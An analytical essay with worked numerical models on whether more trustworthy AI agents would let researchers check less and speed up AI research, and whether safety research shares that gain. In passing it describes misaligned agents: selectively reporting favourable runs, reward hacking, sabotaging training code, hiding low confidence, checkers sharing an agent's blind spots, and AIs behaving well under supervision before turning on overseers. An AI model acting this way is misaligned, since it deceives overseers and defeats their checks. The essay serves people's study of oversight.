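# Does more trustworthy AI speed up AI research, and does safety research share the gain?

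## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI research agent is a program that takes a research task in ordinary language and works on it over many steps. A large language model at its core writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to try next. AI companies now use these agents in their own research. People are still responsible for the results, so they check the agents' work, and their time for checking is limited.

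One argument about the future of the field starts from that limit. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If it makes the agents more trustworthy, people can give them longer tasks and check them less, which should speed up research. This would help research on AI safety, but also research that makes AI systems more capable. Anyone who recommends alignment work because it speeds up research has to account for both effects.

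### A week of research with agents

A researcher wants to know whether a new filter for training data makes a small language model better at arithmetic. On Monday she picks that question over several others and writes down which model sizes, which test and how many repeat runs an answer would require. She asks one agent to write the filter and another to write the test code. The training runs are under way by Tuesday evening; one crashes overnight and an agent restarts it. On Wednesday she notices that an agent has loaded an old version of the dataset, and she tells it to start again with the right one. On Thursday she gets a table of results and a short write-up, and she spends the whole day checking them. She reads the code that removes duplicate questions, reruns one of the numbers, and asks why the largest model gained least. On Friday she decides whether her team should build on the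 finding.

That week includes examples of most of the terms used here. *Delegation* means giving an AI agent a research task to carry out on its own, while a person specifies the task and answers for the result. *Task length* is the time a skilled person would need for the delegated task, not the time the agent takes. If a good engineer would need two days for the filter and the agent finishes in forty minutes, the task length is two days. *Checking*, which took up Thursday, is when a person reads, tests or redoes an agent's work before anyone uses it. An *intervention* is when a person corrects or redirects an agent during a task, as happened on Wednesday.

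*Monitoring* means watching agents while they work, largely automatically, to catch harmful or unauthorised actions, such as copying a password the task does not call for. It does not appear in the story because it mostly runs without her. Monitoring checks the agent's conduct rather than the accuracy of the table, and a good result on either is no evidence of a good result on the other.

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho mapped this kind of work in more detail in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They wanted a task list for AI research like O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks. Their reason was that forecasters rely on things that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of task an AI can finish, and these leave out much of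 what researchers do. One of their examples of the omitted work is coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

The list has more than sixty tasks in six phases. A short reference entry, Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D*, names the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In the example, the researcher decided and designed on Monday, and agents did the building and running. She came back to analyse on Thursday and to decide again on Friday. An agent drafted the write-up, which belongs to the communicate phase, but her name went on it. The run phase also includes work she never sees, such as keeping large clusters of chips healthy and keeping the models that serve the public stable.

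Denain, Kwon and Ho also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. The upper half of the scale mostly measures human involvement. At 2, a person mostly drives and reviews everything. At 3, the AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At 5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. They call their ratings quite subjective, but the step from 4 to 5 bears directly on whether more trustworthy AI would speed up research. An agent at level 4 can already do most of the work. Much of what is left for the person is supervision and approval, and greater trust might remove some of that even if the agent became no more capable.

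### Honest mistakes and misreported results

Suppose Thursday's table is wrong because the agent made a mistake in the code that removes duplicates, so some test questions stayed in the training data and the scores came out too high. The agent was trying to do the job and reported the results it got. This is an honest bug, a failure of *reliability*, which is how often an agent completes a task correctly when it is trying to do what its user asked.

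Alternatively, the code may be correct, but the agent ran the experiment five times, saw an improvement twice, and reported only those two runs because reviewers in its training had tended to approve clean positive results. That is a failure of *alignment*, the degree to which an agent tries to do what its principals (the people or organisations it acts for) intend, including when nobody checks. An early experiment on learning from human feedback produced a simple version of the same failure. A person judging by eye rewarded a simulated robot claw for grasping a ball, and the system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp.

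Ordinary bugs and misalignment call for different evidence. Ordinary bugs are as likely in unchecked work as in checked work, so a researcher who carefully checks fifty tasks learns roughly how often the next fifty similar tasks will go wrong. A misaligned agent's failures may be concentrated in the work that reviewers skip, so she could learn little about that work from an excellent record on the tasks she checked. Programmers long ago stopped reading the machine code their compilers produce, and reliability alone justifies this because a compiler has no stake in what they think of its output. Trusting an agent's unchecked work also requires evidence that the agent isn't misaligned.

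*Warranted trust* is the level of trust that the evidence about an agent supports, whether or not people actually trust it that much. The evidence can come from evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, or from evaluating the process that produced it, such as the AI and the way its developers trained it. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* draws this distinction, though most real evaluation mixes the two. Checking mainly means evaluating outputs, which takes time on every task. Evidence about the process, if anyone can get it, applies to every task the same agent does, so trust could save a lot of labour.

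### Where the argument comes from

Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo gave an early account of AI in terms of delegation and supervision. They described an AI that makes decisions on a person's behalf when asked and has no lasting goals outside the task. This places it between a tool with a fixed interface and a fully autonomous system that pursues its own goals over any length of time. They used the researcher Paul Christiano's notion of alignment, in which an aligned AI is *trying* to do what the person wants, whether or not it succeeds. They argued that people would have to keep evaluating such delegates to keep them trustworthy, and that the difficulty of doing so forces a tradeoff between safety and autonomy. They also saw pressure toward autonomy, because a system that doesn't stop to consult people can act faster than more closely supervised competitors, as high-frequency trading had already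 shown in a narrow domain.

The link between trust and AI research came up in a discussion under Davidson (2023), *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post written as part of Tom Davidson's work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The post estimates the time between AI that can "readily" automate a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that can readily automate all of them. A reader objected that handing nearly all AI research to systems short of human level implies a very high degree of trust in them. The reader wrote that what AI "still can't do" would increasingly be to produce work that people trust enough to leave unreviewed, and suggested that developers who had solved that problem would already have more or less automated alignment research.

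In answering the objection, Davidson agreed that people's last job may be to make sure that they understand and trust the AIs' output, and he called a lack of trust "a plausible bottleneck to full automation of AI research". But he disagreed that automating alignment research was the only way past it. Human researchers might do the alignment work that earns the trust, or developers might trust the AIs' output without believing that the AIs are aligned. For example, developers could split the work into narrow tasks for many AIs that do not act as agents and seem to pose no risk, have different AIs check one another for signs of deception, or test the AIs with staged temptations so often that an AI would mistake any real chance to deceive for another test. He thought confidence that the AIs are aligned was both a better and a more likely basis for trust than these methods.

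His reply also makes a point about definitions. In the post, AI can "readily" automate a task if less than a year of engineering and reorganisation would make it work at a profit. A company could therefore have AI that could do all of its research and still choose not to let it. On this view, trust affects how companies use AI but not what it can do. In the post, Davidson expected this sort of caution to matter more outside AI research. He guessed that aligned AI would need about ten years to spread through the wider economy, against roughly three for its abilities to develop, partly because people would hesitate to hand over decisions. Within AI research he expected use to follow ability fairly closely, since regulation would restrict it less and companies would have strong reasons to deploy. He granted that trust might be a bottleneck, but his forecast did not rely on it being one.

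Another participant cautioned that companies might let the AIs go ahead without trusting them, or might trust them wrongly because the AIs had deceived them.

### The four links

*Capabilities research* is work that makes AI systems able to do more. *Safety research* is work that makes them aligned, understood or controllable, and it includes alignment research. *Labour uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful research work done per human researcher. The *research speed-up* is the factor by which research progress speeds up. If the researcher in the example used to finish one study a month and now finishes three, her labour uplift is three. Progress may speed up by less than that, because experiments need chips as well as people. If her team's chips were already busy, the additional experiments have to wait.

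With these terms the argument has four links:

1. Gains in alignment raise warranted trust in agents.
2. Warranted trust lets people delegate longer tasks and check less.
3. Longer tasks and lighter checking raise labour uplift, and with it the speed of research.
4. Capabilities research and safety research share the extra speed in some proportion.

Better alignment raises warranted trust only if somebody can tell that alignment has improved. A commenter under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, a post on handing safety work over to AI systems, asked how people who cannot tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could justifiably come to trust an AI that they trained to make such arguments. The commenter imagined a foundation in 2020 that believes human-level AI will arrive around 2050. The foundation wants an AI that would admit it if this belief rested on social conformity,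 but it can train the AI only on its own writings. It is hard to see how that training would produce the admission. In the discussion of Davidson's post, someone else described how a failure of this kind would look from inside. If developers select AIs for good results under supervision, and the AIs turn on them only once they are collectively strong enough, automation seems to go well until the end, and anyone who distrusts it seems paranoid. Better alignment could also fail to raise trust much if most of what reviewers catch is honest bugs, because a better-aligned agent would then need almost as much checking as before.

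Even when people have good reason to trust an AI, they may check its work just as much, because they also read results for other reasons, such as learning what to try next. For other tasks trust hardly matters, because verifying an answer is much easier than finding it. Davidson's post lists this among the features that make a task easy to automate, since people can then rely on the output. Checking less could also undermine the trust that allowed it. Tallinn and Ngo pointed to experiments in which a program learned to imitate human evaluations and then replaced the human evaluators. When people stopped supplying fresh judgements, the agents it was scoring eventually found bad behaviour that received high scores.

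Both reservations from the Davidson exchange apply to this part of the chain. If companies can trust AIs' work because the AIs check one another, they may reduce human checking without any gain in alignment, and alignment research would not be responsible for any resulting speed-up. If companies drop human checking without good reason to trust the AIs, research speeds up without that trust ever becoming justified. Later gains in alignment would then make research safer but not faster, because there would be little checking left to remove.

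Lighter checking speeds up research only where checking was holding it back. Some testimony suggests that it was, at least for code. In March 2026 Anthropic released a feature in which a team of agents reviews proposed changes to a program. The newsletter essay *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* quotes Boris Cherny, who built the company's coding agent Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic first made the feature for itself because "reviews were the bottleneck". This is one engineer's account, given while introducing a product, and the remedy was to have more AI do the checking. Elsewhere the limit may be chips, the agents' ability, or the choice of what to study. In 2023 Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8, though he called the size of the effect a massive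 uncertainty. On those figures, even automating 40% of the tasks less than doubles the pace while people still do the rest, and checking is likely to be among the last tasks automated.

It is an open question how much of the extra speed would go to safety research, and the share could be close to zero. Companies decide where freed researchers and chips go, and they may send nearly all of them to capabilities research. The two kinds of research may also differ in how much checking they need to begin with. In his essay, Carlsmith takes some comfort in what they have in common. The problems of evaluating AI work can slow the automation of capabilities research too, and to the extent that they hold up other valuable uses of AI, we should expect a great deal of effort to go into solving them, so safety researchers would not have to solve them alone. But if anyone can use a solution for safety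 research, capabilities researchers can use it too. They would gain least from it where they could already test their results without a person's help.

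## A model of how checking limits AI research labour

A team's gain from lighter checking depends on how long its tasks are, how often the agent gets them right, how long a check takes, and how much harm a missed fault does. A small model is enough to calculate the gain. Its numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### Useful output per human hour

Imagine a researcher who hands an agent one task after another. She spends time specifying each task, checking the result, and repairing the damage from any faults she missed. What she gets for that time is:

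> useful output per human hour = (task length × success rate) ÷ (time to specify + time to check + time lost to missed faults)

Suppose the tasks would each take a skilled person 4 hours, and the agent completes 80% of them correctly. She spends 15 minutes specifying a task and an hour checking it. Assume for now that her check catches every fault and that she throws faulty work away. The agent then gives her 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 hours of useful work per task for 1.25 hours of her time, or 2.56 hours of work per human hour. If that figure were 1, the agent would be no help, since she could have done the work herself in the same time.

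If she instead checks a random quarter of the tasks, her checking time falls to an average of 15 minutes per task. But a fifth of the unchecked tasks are faulty, so 15% of all tasks put a fault into later work. If each fault takes 2 hours to trace and repair, that adds 18 minutes per task, and her output rises to 4.0. If each takes 10 hours, that adds an hour and a half per task, and her output drops to 1.6, well below what she got by checking everything. If the agent's success rate then rises to 95%, with each missed fault still taking 10 hours, she again gets more done by checking a quarter of the tasks than by checking them all.

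| Success rate | Cost of a missed fault | Output if she checks every task | Output if she checks a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours | 2.56 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 10 hours | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 10 hours | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The time lost to a missed fault depends a lot on how soon somebody notices it. If test questions leak into the training data and a colleague spots them the next day, the repair takes an afternoon. If the team has already built two more studies on the result, it could take weeks. The researcher with the 80% agent and the light checks would do better without the agent if each missed fault took up more than 18 hours.

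According to the argument for trust, agents could also be given longer tasks, but this would help only a little. If a check always takes a quarter of the task length, an 8-hour task needs a 2-hour check. Her output rises only from 2.56 to 2.84, and it can never pass 3.2, however long the tasks are. These figures also assume that the success rate stays the same for longer tasks, which is unlikely. If an 8-hour task is like two 4-hour tasks in a row and both have to go right, the agent succeeds 64% of the time and her output falls to 2.3.

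So longer tasks help mainly where checking takes little time compared with doing the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, uses this comparison to judge whether a tool is worth having. Software that copies fields out of documents is worth having even if people review everything, because checking is much quicker than copying. A tool isn't worth having when checking a judgement takes nearly as long as making it.

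Reviewing AI drafts can also make tasks wait longer, even when it saves time on the average task. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that works through a queue of tasks, either by hand or by reviewing AI drafts. In its example, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that gets past the reviewer and comes back as rework, which brings the average to 0.85 hours. Because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it, tasks wait longer with AI drafts unless the incoming work would take up more than about 76% of the team's capacity if done by hand.

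### When to skip a check

The examples follow from one rule. Call the chance of a fault *q*, the chance that a check would catch it *d*, the time lost if it gets through *C*, and the time the check takes *c*. If the researcher skips the check, she can expect to lose *q* × *C* hours. If she does the check, she spends *c* hours for certain and still loses *q* × (1 − *d*) × *C* on average to faults that the check doesn't catch. Comparing the two gives:

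> skip the check if *q* × *d* × *C* is less than *c*

With an 80% success rate, a perfect check and 2-hour faults, the left side is 0.4 hours, less than the hour a check takes, so she should skip the check. With 10-hour faults it is 2 hours, so she should check. If the success rate then rises to 95%, it falls to half an hour, and she should skip the check again. If a caught fault also takes time to fix, *C* is the additional time she loses by finding it late. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) has an equivalent condition for data that software extracts from financial documents. The condition subtracts the errors that remain after review, so fewer reviews are worthwhile when the reviewer is mediocre. A single confidence threshold for all tasks is therefore generally wrong, because the harm an error does and the quality of the review vary from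 task to task.

If all the tasks were alike, under the rule she would check either everything or nothing. With 2-hour faults, checking nothing gives 4.9 hours of work per human hour, compared with the 4.0 she got from checking a quarter. In practice she has good reason to check some of the work, because some tasks are riskier than others and she can only learn the fault rate by checking.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) refines the rule by letting the reviewer decide how long to look. In its main example, a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find a fault and 10 minutes to repair it, while a missed fault leads to 10 hours of lost time. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that rate, a sensible reviewer checks for longer when the AI is worse, about 12 minutes per draft if 10% are faulty and less than a minute if 1% are.

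The share of faulty drafts that get through stays at 0.85% in both cases. As long as people still check, a more reliable AI speeds up the work but doesn't lower this share, because reviewers check for less time. Making faults easier to find does lower it. The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumption about how a search for faults goes, and they change if, say, the reviewer stops at the first fault.

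The model also estimates the time lost by trusting an AI too much or too little. If a reviewer believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is, and the true fault rate is high enough that some checking still seems worthwhile to him, he saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the additional faults are dealt with. A reviewer who trusts the AI ten times too little loses only 7 minutes. A company that measures how quickly its researchers finish tasks would count the first reviewer's mistake as a productivity gain, because the time lost to the additional faults shows up only later.

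### Rare, severe harm

Some failures lose far more than ten hours of work. An agent might sabotage the code that trains the next model, or leave a hidden way into the company's systems. Suppose such a failure would lose 20,000 hours, roughly what ten people work in a year, and a one-hour check would catch it. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 per task, skipping the check loses 2 hours on average, so the researcher should check every task, even if the agent never makes an ordinary mistake. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the average loss is 12 minutes, and this risk alone no longer justifies the check.

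Gains in alignment and gains in reliability have different effects here. The next table gives the total expected loss from skipping a check, including the severe harm and ordinary faults at 10 hours each.

| | Severe harm in 1 task in 10,000 | Severe harm in 1 task in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success rate | 4.0 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 95% success rate | 2.5 hours | 0.7 hours |

Only the bottom right figure is below the one hour that a check takes. If the severe risk stays at 1 in 10,000, making the agent more reliable isn't enough, because even a 100% success rate would leave an expected loss of 2 hours. Better alignment isn't enough at 80% success either, because ordinary faults alone justify the check. In this example, alignment research saves checking time only once the agent is already reliable, and at that point it is the only way to save more. In practice, reliability and alignment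 are harder to separate, because an honest mistake can also do enormous damage, such as deleting a dataset that nobody backed up.

A misaligned agent might hide what it has done. If the check would catch sabotage only a quarter of the time, then even if the chance of sabotage is 1 in 10,000, the check saves half an hour on average and takes an hour. Under the rule, the researcher should skip it, though the agent is as dangerous as before. She needs a better check or another protection, such as monitoring, or she should keep the task away from the agent. Lighter checking is therefore poor evidence that people trust an agent, because they may have found that their checks don't work.

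It is also very hard to show by checking outputs that a severe risk is low. As Lijo notes, to be 95% confident that a fault rate is below some threshold, a team must do about three divided by that threshold checks and find no faults. If a check takes one hour and a fault loses 10 hours, the threshold is 1 in 10 and about 30 clean checks are enough. If a fault loses 20,000 hours, the threshold is 1 in 20,000 and the team needs about 60,000 clean checks. Those would take 60,000 hours, three times the loss the team was worried about. The team would have to start again for a new model or a new kind of task, and even if every check were clean, there could still be sabotage in unchecked work. Evidence about the process that produced the agent would therefore be very valuable.

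Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people can either check everything the AIs do, which slows the work down, or stop checking, which gives the AIs an opportunity to take power. She considered it crucial to work out how alignment, control and interpretability techniques could together make people comfortable relying on the AIs' output.

### What economists know about supervision

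Managers faced this problem long before AI. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, showed why firms often put specialists above generalists. Production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare or difficult ones up to people who know more, so that experts spend their time where it is most valuable.

The same arrangement could save a lot of checking. For the agent with the 80% success rate and 10-hour faults, checking a random quarter of the tasks gave an output of only 1.6. Suppose the agent flags the tasks where its confidence is low, and the flagged quarter contains three quarters of all the faults. If the researcher checks only those, her output is 3.2, which is double the random-check figure and higher than if she checked everything. But this works only if the agent can identify where it is likely to be wrong and reports it.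 An agent that conceals low confidence to look competent would flag the wrong tasks, and the researcher would do better to pick at random. *The Checking Problem* recommends asking vendors whether a system can tell when it is wrong, instead of how accurate it is.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, dealt with a boss who can overrule a subordinate but may not know enough to do so. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it passes to the subordinate whenever the boss approves a proposal without having looked into it. In their model the boss investigates up to the point where

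> (1 − *e* × *α*) × *B* = the cost of investigating a little more

*B* is what she gains from her preferred project, and *e* is the chance that the subordinate has found out what the projects are worth. The last term, *α*, is congruence, the share of *B* she can expect if the subordinate gets his own preferred project. Congruence is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment, and *e* is loosely a measure of competence.

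Competence (*e*) and congruence (*α*) are multiplied together, so each matters more when the other is high. If *B* is 100, *e* is 0.8 and *α* is 0.5, the left side, which is what the boss gains from investigating, is 60. Raising competence to 0.95 lowers it only to 52.5. Raising congruence to 0.9 instead lowers it to 28, and raising both lowers it to 14.5. If congruence were zero, greater competence would give her no reason to investigate less. The main model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is never terrible for the boss. Aghion and Tirole suggest that she may do best to keep formal authority where he could impose very bad decisions.

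Their analysis includes a benefit of light supervision that may not carry over to AI. People put more effort into finding good projects when their boss is less likely to overrule them, so Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm always gives its managers slightly too many subordinates to supervise properly. A language model has no obvious reason to work harder when it is supervised less. If it doesn't, an overloaded supervisor loses control of the work without getting extra effort in return.

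Overloaded people also check less of what they receive. In Aghion and Tirole's model, bosses with too many subordinates or too little time approve more proposals unread. Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar result for people who review AI drafts. Checking one draft delays everything else in the queue, so it makes sense for a busier reviewer to check only the riskier drafts. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the queue gets longer. The risk at which the reviewer starts checking then rises from about 11% to about 33%, so checking falls even though the drafts need it more. A research team that runs more agents per person could also start checking less, without anyone deciding to trust the agents more.

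### Using AI to check AI

One objection is that people shouldn't be doing the checking. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, argues that review works only if the reviewer can keep pace with the author. A competent developer writes a few hundred careful lines of code a day, and a language model can produce that many in seconds. He expects human reviewers to burn out and start approving everything, and concludes that the only stable arrangement for code is for AI to both write and review it. On this view, the limit in the model is a temporary result of bad organisation.

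The arithmetic partly supports him, since for ordinary bugs an AI checker doesn't need to be very good to be worth having. If the researcher with the 80% agent and 10-hour faults had an AI checker that took none of her time and caught four faults out of five, her output would rise from 2.56 to 4.9. A checker that caught only half the faults would do as well as an hour of her own perfect checking on every task.

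She does need to know how good the checkers are. One that catches 30% of the faults would cut her output to 1.9, and she couldn't tell it from the good one by counting the tasks it approved. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat human capacity to verify work as the main constraint on an economy full of AI agents. They warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems tend to have the same blind spots. If the checker is a copy of the agent, it is likely to miss the agent's mistakes.

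Lijo's experiment shows how easily trust can go wrong inside such a system. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs on company finances in which he had planted wrong figures. It could look up any of nine figures in the original filings. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking a whole brief was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were faulty.

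In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups on 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to an expected loss of 135 minutes. In another version, he added a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The reviewer often repeated the warning and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error.

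This test used one model, explicit prices and planted errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to research. The cause of the failure probably does carry over, at least in part. The reviewer was able to find the errors but relied on a false claim about how trustworthy the drafter was, so somebody still had to judge that trustworthiness correctly.

In another part of the experiment, a smaller model drafted the briefs with no errors planted, and the reviewer checked every line of 20 of them and found nothing to correct. Having the small model write and the larger one review cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write the briefs alone. Lijo could know that skipping the review was justified only because he had counted the small model's clean drafts. He had 140 by then, and about 67 were enough at those prices.

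Having to trust the checker instead of the research agents may still be an improvement. A checker has a narrower job than a research agent, and one well-tested checker can cover the work of many agents. Researchers can test it by planting faults and seeing how many it finds, though planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. Such a checker could handle much of the ordinary checking.

An AI checker helps much less with severe harm. If the agent and the checker are misaligned in the same way, the checker might let sabotage through every time. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of 20,000 hours, that adds back 2 hours of expected loss per task. The researcher with the good AI checker then gets 1.2 hours of work per human hour, less than half what she would get by checking everything herself. To remove the human check when severe harm is possible, she needs good reason to think that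 at least one of the two systems is aligned.

### How much checking holds back a researcher's work

Research includes more than delegated tasks, so output per task overstates the gain. Under Amdahl's law, however much one part of a job speeds up, the part that stays the same limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a researcher used to spend 15% of her time checking results, 5% deciding what to study and 80% on everything else. If agents did that 80% instantly, each project would still take a fifth of the time it used to, so she could work at most 5 times as fast. If more trustworthy agents also let her cut checking to 5% of her original working time, each project would take a tenth of the time it used to, and she could work at most 10 times as fast.

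Those caps assume that the agents' share takes no time. If the agents only halve the time for the 80%, the same cut in checking raises her speed from 1.7 times the original to 2.0 times. If they do it ten times as fast, her speed rises from 3.6 times the original to 5.6 times. Trust matters more as agents get better at everything else, so its effect could stay small for years and then become large. Even with no checking, her speed would be capped at 20 times the original, because she would still have to decide what to study.

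The shares vary a lot between kinds of work, and they may change once agents do the work, because people often take longer to check someone else's work than their own. For the professional tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, Lijo calculates that expert review alone would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times. In a more general model by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI accelerates research depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Checking falls under the third factor, as does any other task that agents can't take over.

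### From more labour to faster progress

The research speed-up is smaller than the labour uplift because experiments also need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple version of the standard economic model to calculate the difference. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling labour without adding chips then makes algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2).

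Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, ran the calculation in the other direction. She started from the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Models improve both because algorithms get better and because companies use more computing power to train them, so if better algorithms accounted for the whole speed-up, algorithmic progress would have to be more than twice as fast. She settled on 2 to 3 times, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9 when squared.

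She then raised the figure to about 10, but stressed that it was very uncertain. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each new one takes more work, and the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. If she is right, a one-off cut in checking would speed up research only temporarily, unless agents kept improving or people kept finding ways to check less.

Applying her square root to the first example considerably shrinks the benefit of lighter checking. Going from 2.56 to 4.0 hours of work per human hour raises labour by 56%, which would speed up algorithmic progress by 25% if all the research were of this kind. Cutting checking doubled Amdahl's cap, but even a doubling of labour would speed up progress by only about 41%.

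The result depends on how much weight labour gets. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and treats any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. Across that range, doubling labour makes algorithmic progress 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. The essay also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which more research labour does not speed up. On its central figures, quadrupling labour makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. These formulas may fail for very large changes. If researchers can't do anything useful without more chips, even a tenfold gain in labour could achieve very little.

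Companies can also buy more chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to increase their computing power to match. If research labour and computing power both doubled, the rate of algorithmic progress would double too. Lighter checking might then speed up progress by more than the square root implies, but part of the gain would come from the new chips, and a company that couldn't get them would see a smaller speed-up.

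The kind of labour people gain also matters. Redwood Research considers employees who work four times as fast much more useful to a company than four times as many employees. Ten people can't finish a study in a tenth of the time if each step depends on the one before. Lighter checking mostly lets each person run more agents at once, which is closer to hiring more staff.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, describes limits to how much work of that kind research can absorb. Two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one would, whereas twice as many factories make twice as many goods. Some steps in an experiment also have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. A million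 AI researchers would have to find a million different useful things to do, learn from each other's results and combine them. If they were copies of one model, they would also have correlated biases, so they would tend to have the same ideas.

Trammell doesn't think this sets a permanent limit. Better coordination tools, such as Anthropic's teams of agents, raise the number of researchers a project can use, and AIs that share code and experiment logs may be much easier to coordinate than people. He argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of coordinating them, and hardly anyone has measured the second. He suggests giving the same well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of agents to find out when adding more stops helping.

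Lighter checking can still speed up work that has to happen in order, because later steps often have to wait for the checks. The researcher with the arithmetic filter spent all of Thursday checking and couldn't decide what to do next until Friday. If she could safely skip that day, each study would take four working days instead of five, and a line of research in which every study builds on the last would move 25% faster. The gain would be much smaller for three-month training runs, because a day of checking hardly delays the next run.

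## Arguments over which kind of research gains more from lighter checking

The calculations so far treat AI research as one field, but lighter checking may help some kinds of research much more than others. Finding better ways to train models, for example, may gain a very different amount from studying whether a model deceives its users. Some people expect capabilities and safety research to gain equally, because both use the same agents. Others expect capabilities research to gain more, because its results are easier to score. Safety research could also gain more, because its results can be so hard to judge that people have to trust whoever produced them.

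It isn't obvious how to compare speed-ups in the two fields, because each is relative to the field's own earlier pace. Doubling one field's pace may produce much more or much less than doubling the other's. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this point about the phrase "as fast as". According to the note, the important question is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before AI reaches that level.

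### The same agents in both fields

Much safety research is ordinary engineering. A researcher testing whether a training method makes a model more honest has agents write code, start training runs and tabulate the results, as the researcher with the arithmetic filter did. If a more trustworthy agent lets either researcher stop reading the code that loads the data, it lets the other stop too.

Both fields are also held back because agents are unreliable where there is no correct answer to compare with and poor at messy conceptual questions. Some safety researchers want to improve only the abilities that alignment research needs most, such as philosophical reasoning, but critics doubt that anyone can confine such an improvement to one field. Asking a model to think step by step once looked like a modest way to get better answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models. Improvements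 in trustworthiness may be just as hard to confine to safety research.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that alignment problems may hold back capabilities research, which gives companies a reason to solve them. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this overlap but thinks the solutions could come too late. A company might automate capabilities research long before it turns to biology or other sciences that are hard to evaluate. It might also get good results on hard-to-judge work only by training much more powerful AIs on tasks with clear scores and relying on their abilities to carry over. Those AIs would be more likely to scheme, working covertly toward their own goals.

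The argument that safety research and other AI research gain equally therefore works well for coding and routine experiments, but less well for other work. Two researchers using the same agent don't benefit equally if one spends ten minutes checking its work and the other spends a day.

Even if both kinds of research sped up equally, safeguards could arrive too late. Suppose AI will reach some dangerous capability in five years. A safeguard against it needs three years of research, plus one year for companies and regulators to adopt it, so it will be ready a year early. If both kinds of research go twice as fast but adoption still takes a year, the safeguard and the danger arrive together after two and a half years. If both go three times as fast, the safeguard arrives four months late. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the concern that human and institutional responses may not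 speed up along with AI research.

### Scores and second chances in capabilities research

In much capabilities research, a team changes how it trains a model, measures how well the model predicts text or performs on a benchmark, and keeps the change if the score improves. An agent can repeat that cycle many times without anyone reading its work in between. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification. People can safely use AI to find mathematical proofs because they can confirm a proof without knowing how the AI found it. Thalidomide is the opposite case, because chemists could synthesise it before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

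Even vague questions in capabilities research tend to get a measurable answer eventually. Nobody can score a research idea when it is proposed, but if it is good, benchmark results should later improve. The AI Security Institute note describes a trade-off between the directness and safety of feedback. A company that wants an AI to make money could train it on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, and finally on the value of a whole company. Each step is more informative and riskier, but even a careless company could probably survive several failures.

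Alignment research may have no such series of steps. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. Rewarding research that looks good to human reviewers is a safer substitute, but it may mostly teach agents to produce research that looks good. The note claims only that getting feedback on capabilities research is usually not the dangerous part, not that automating this research is safe.

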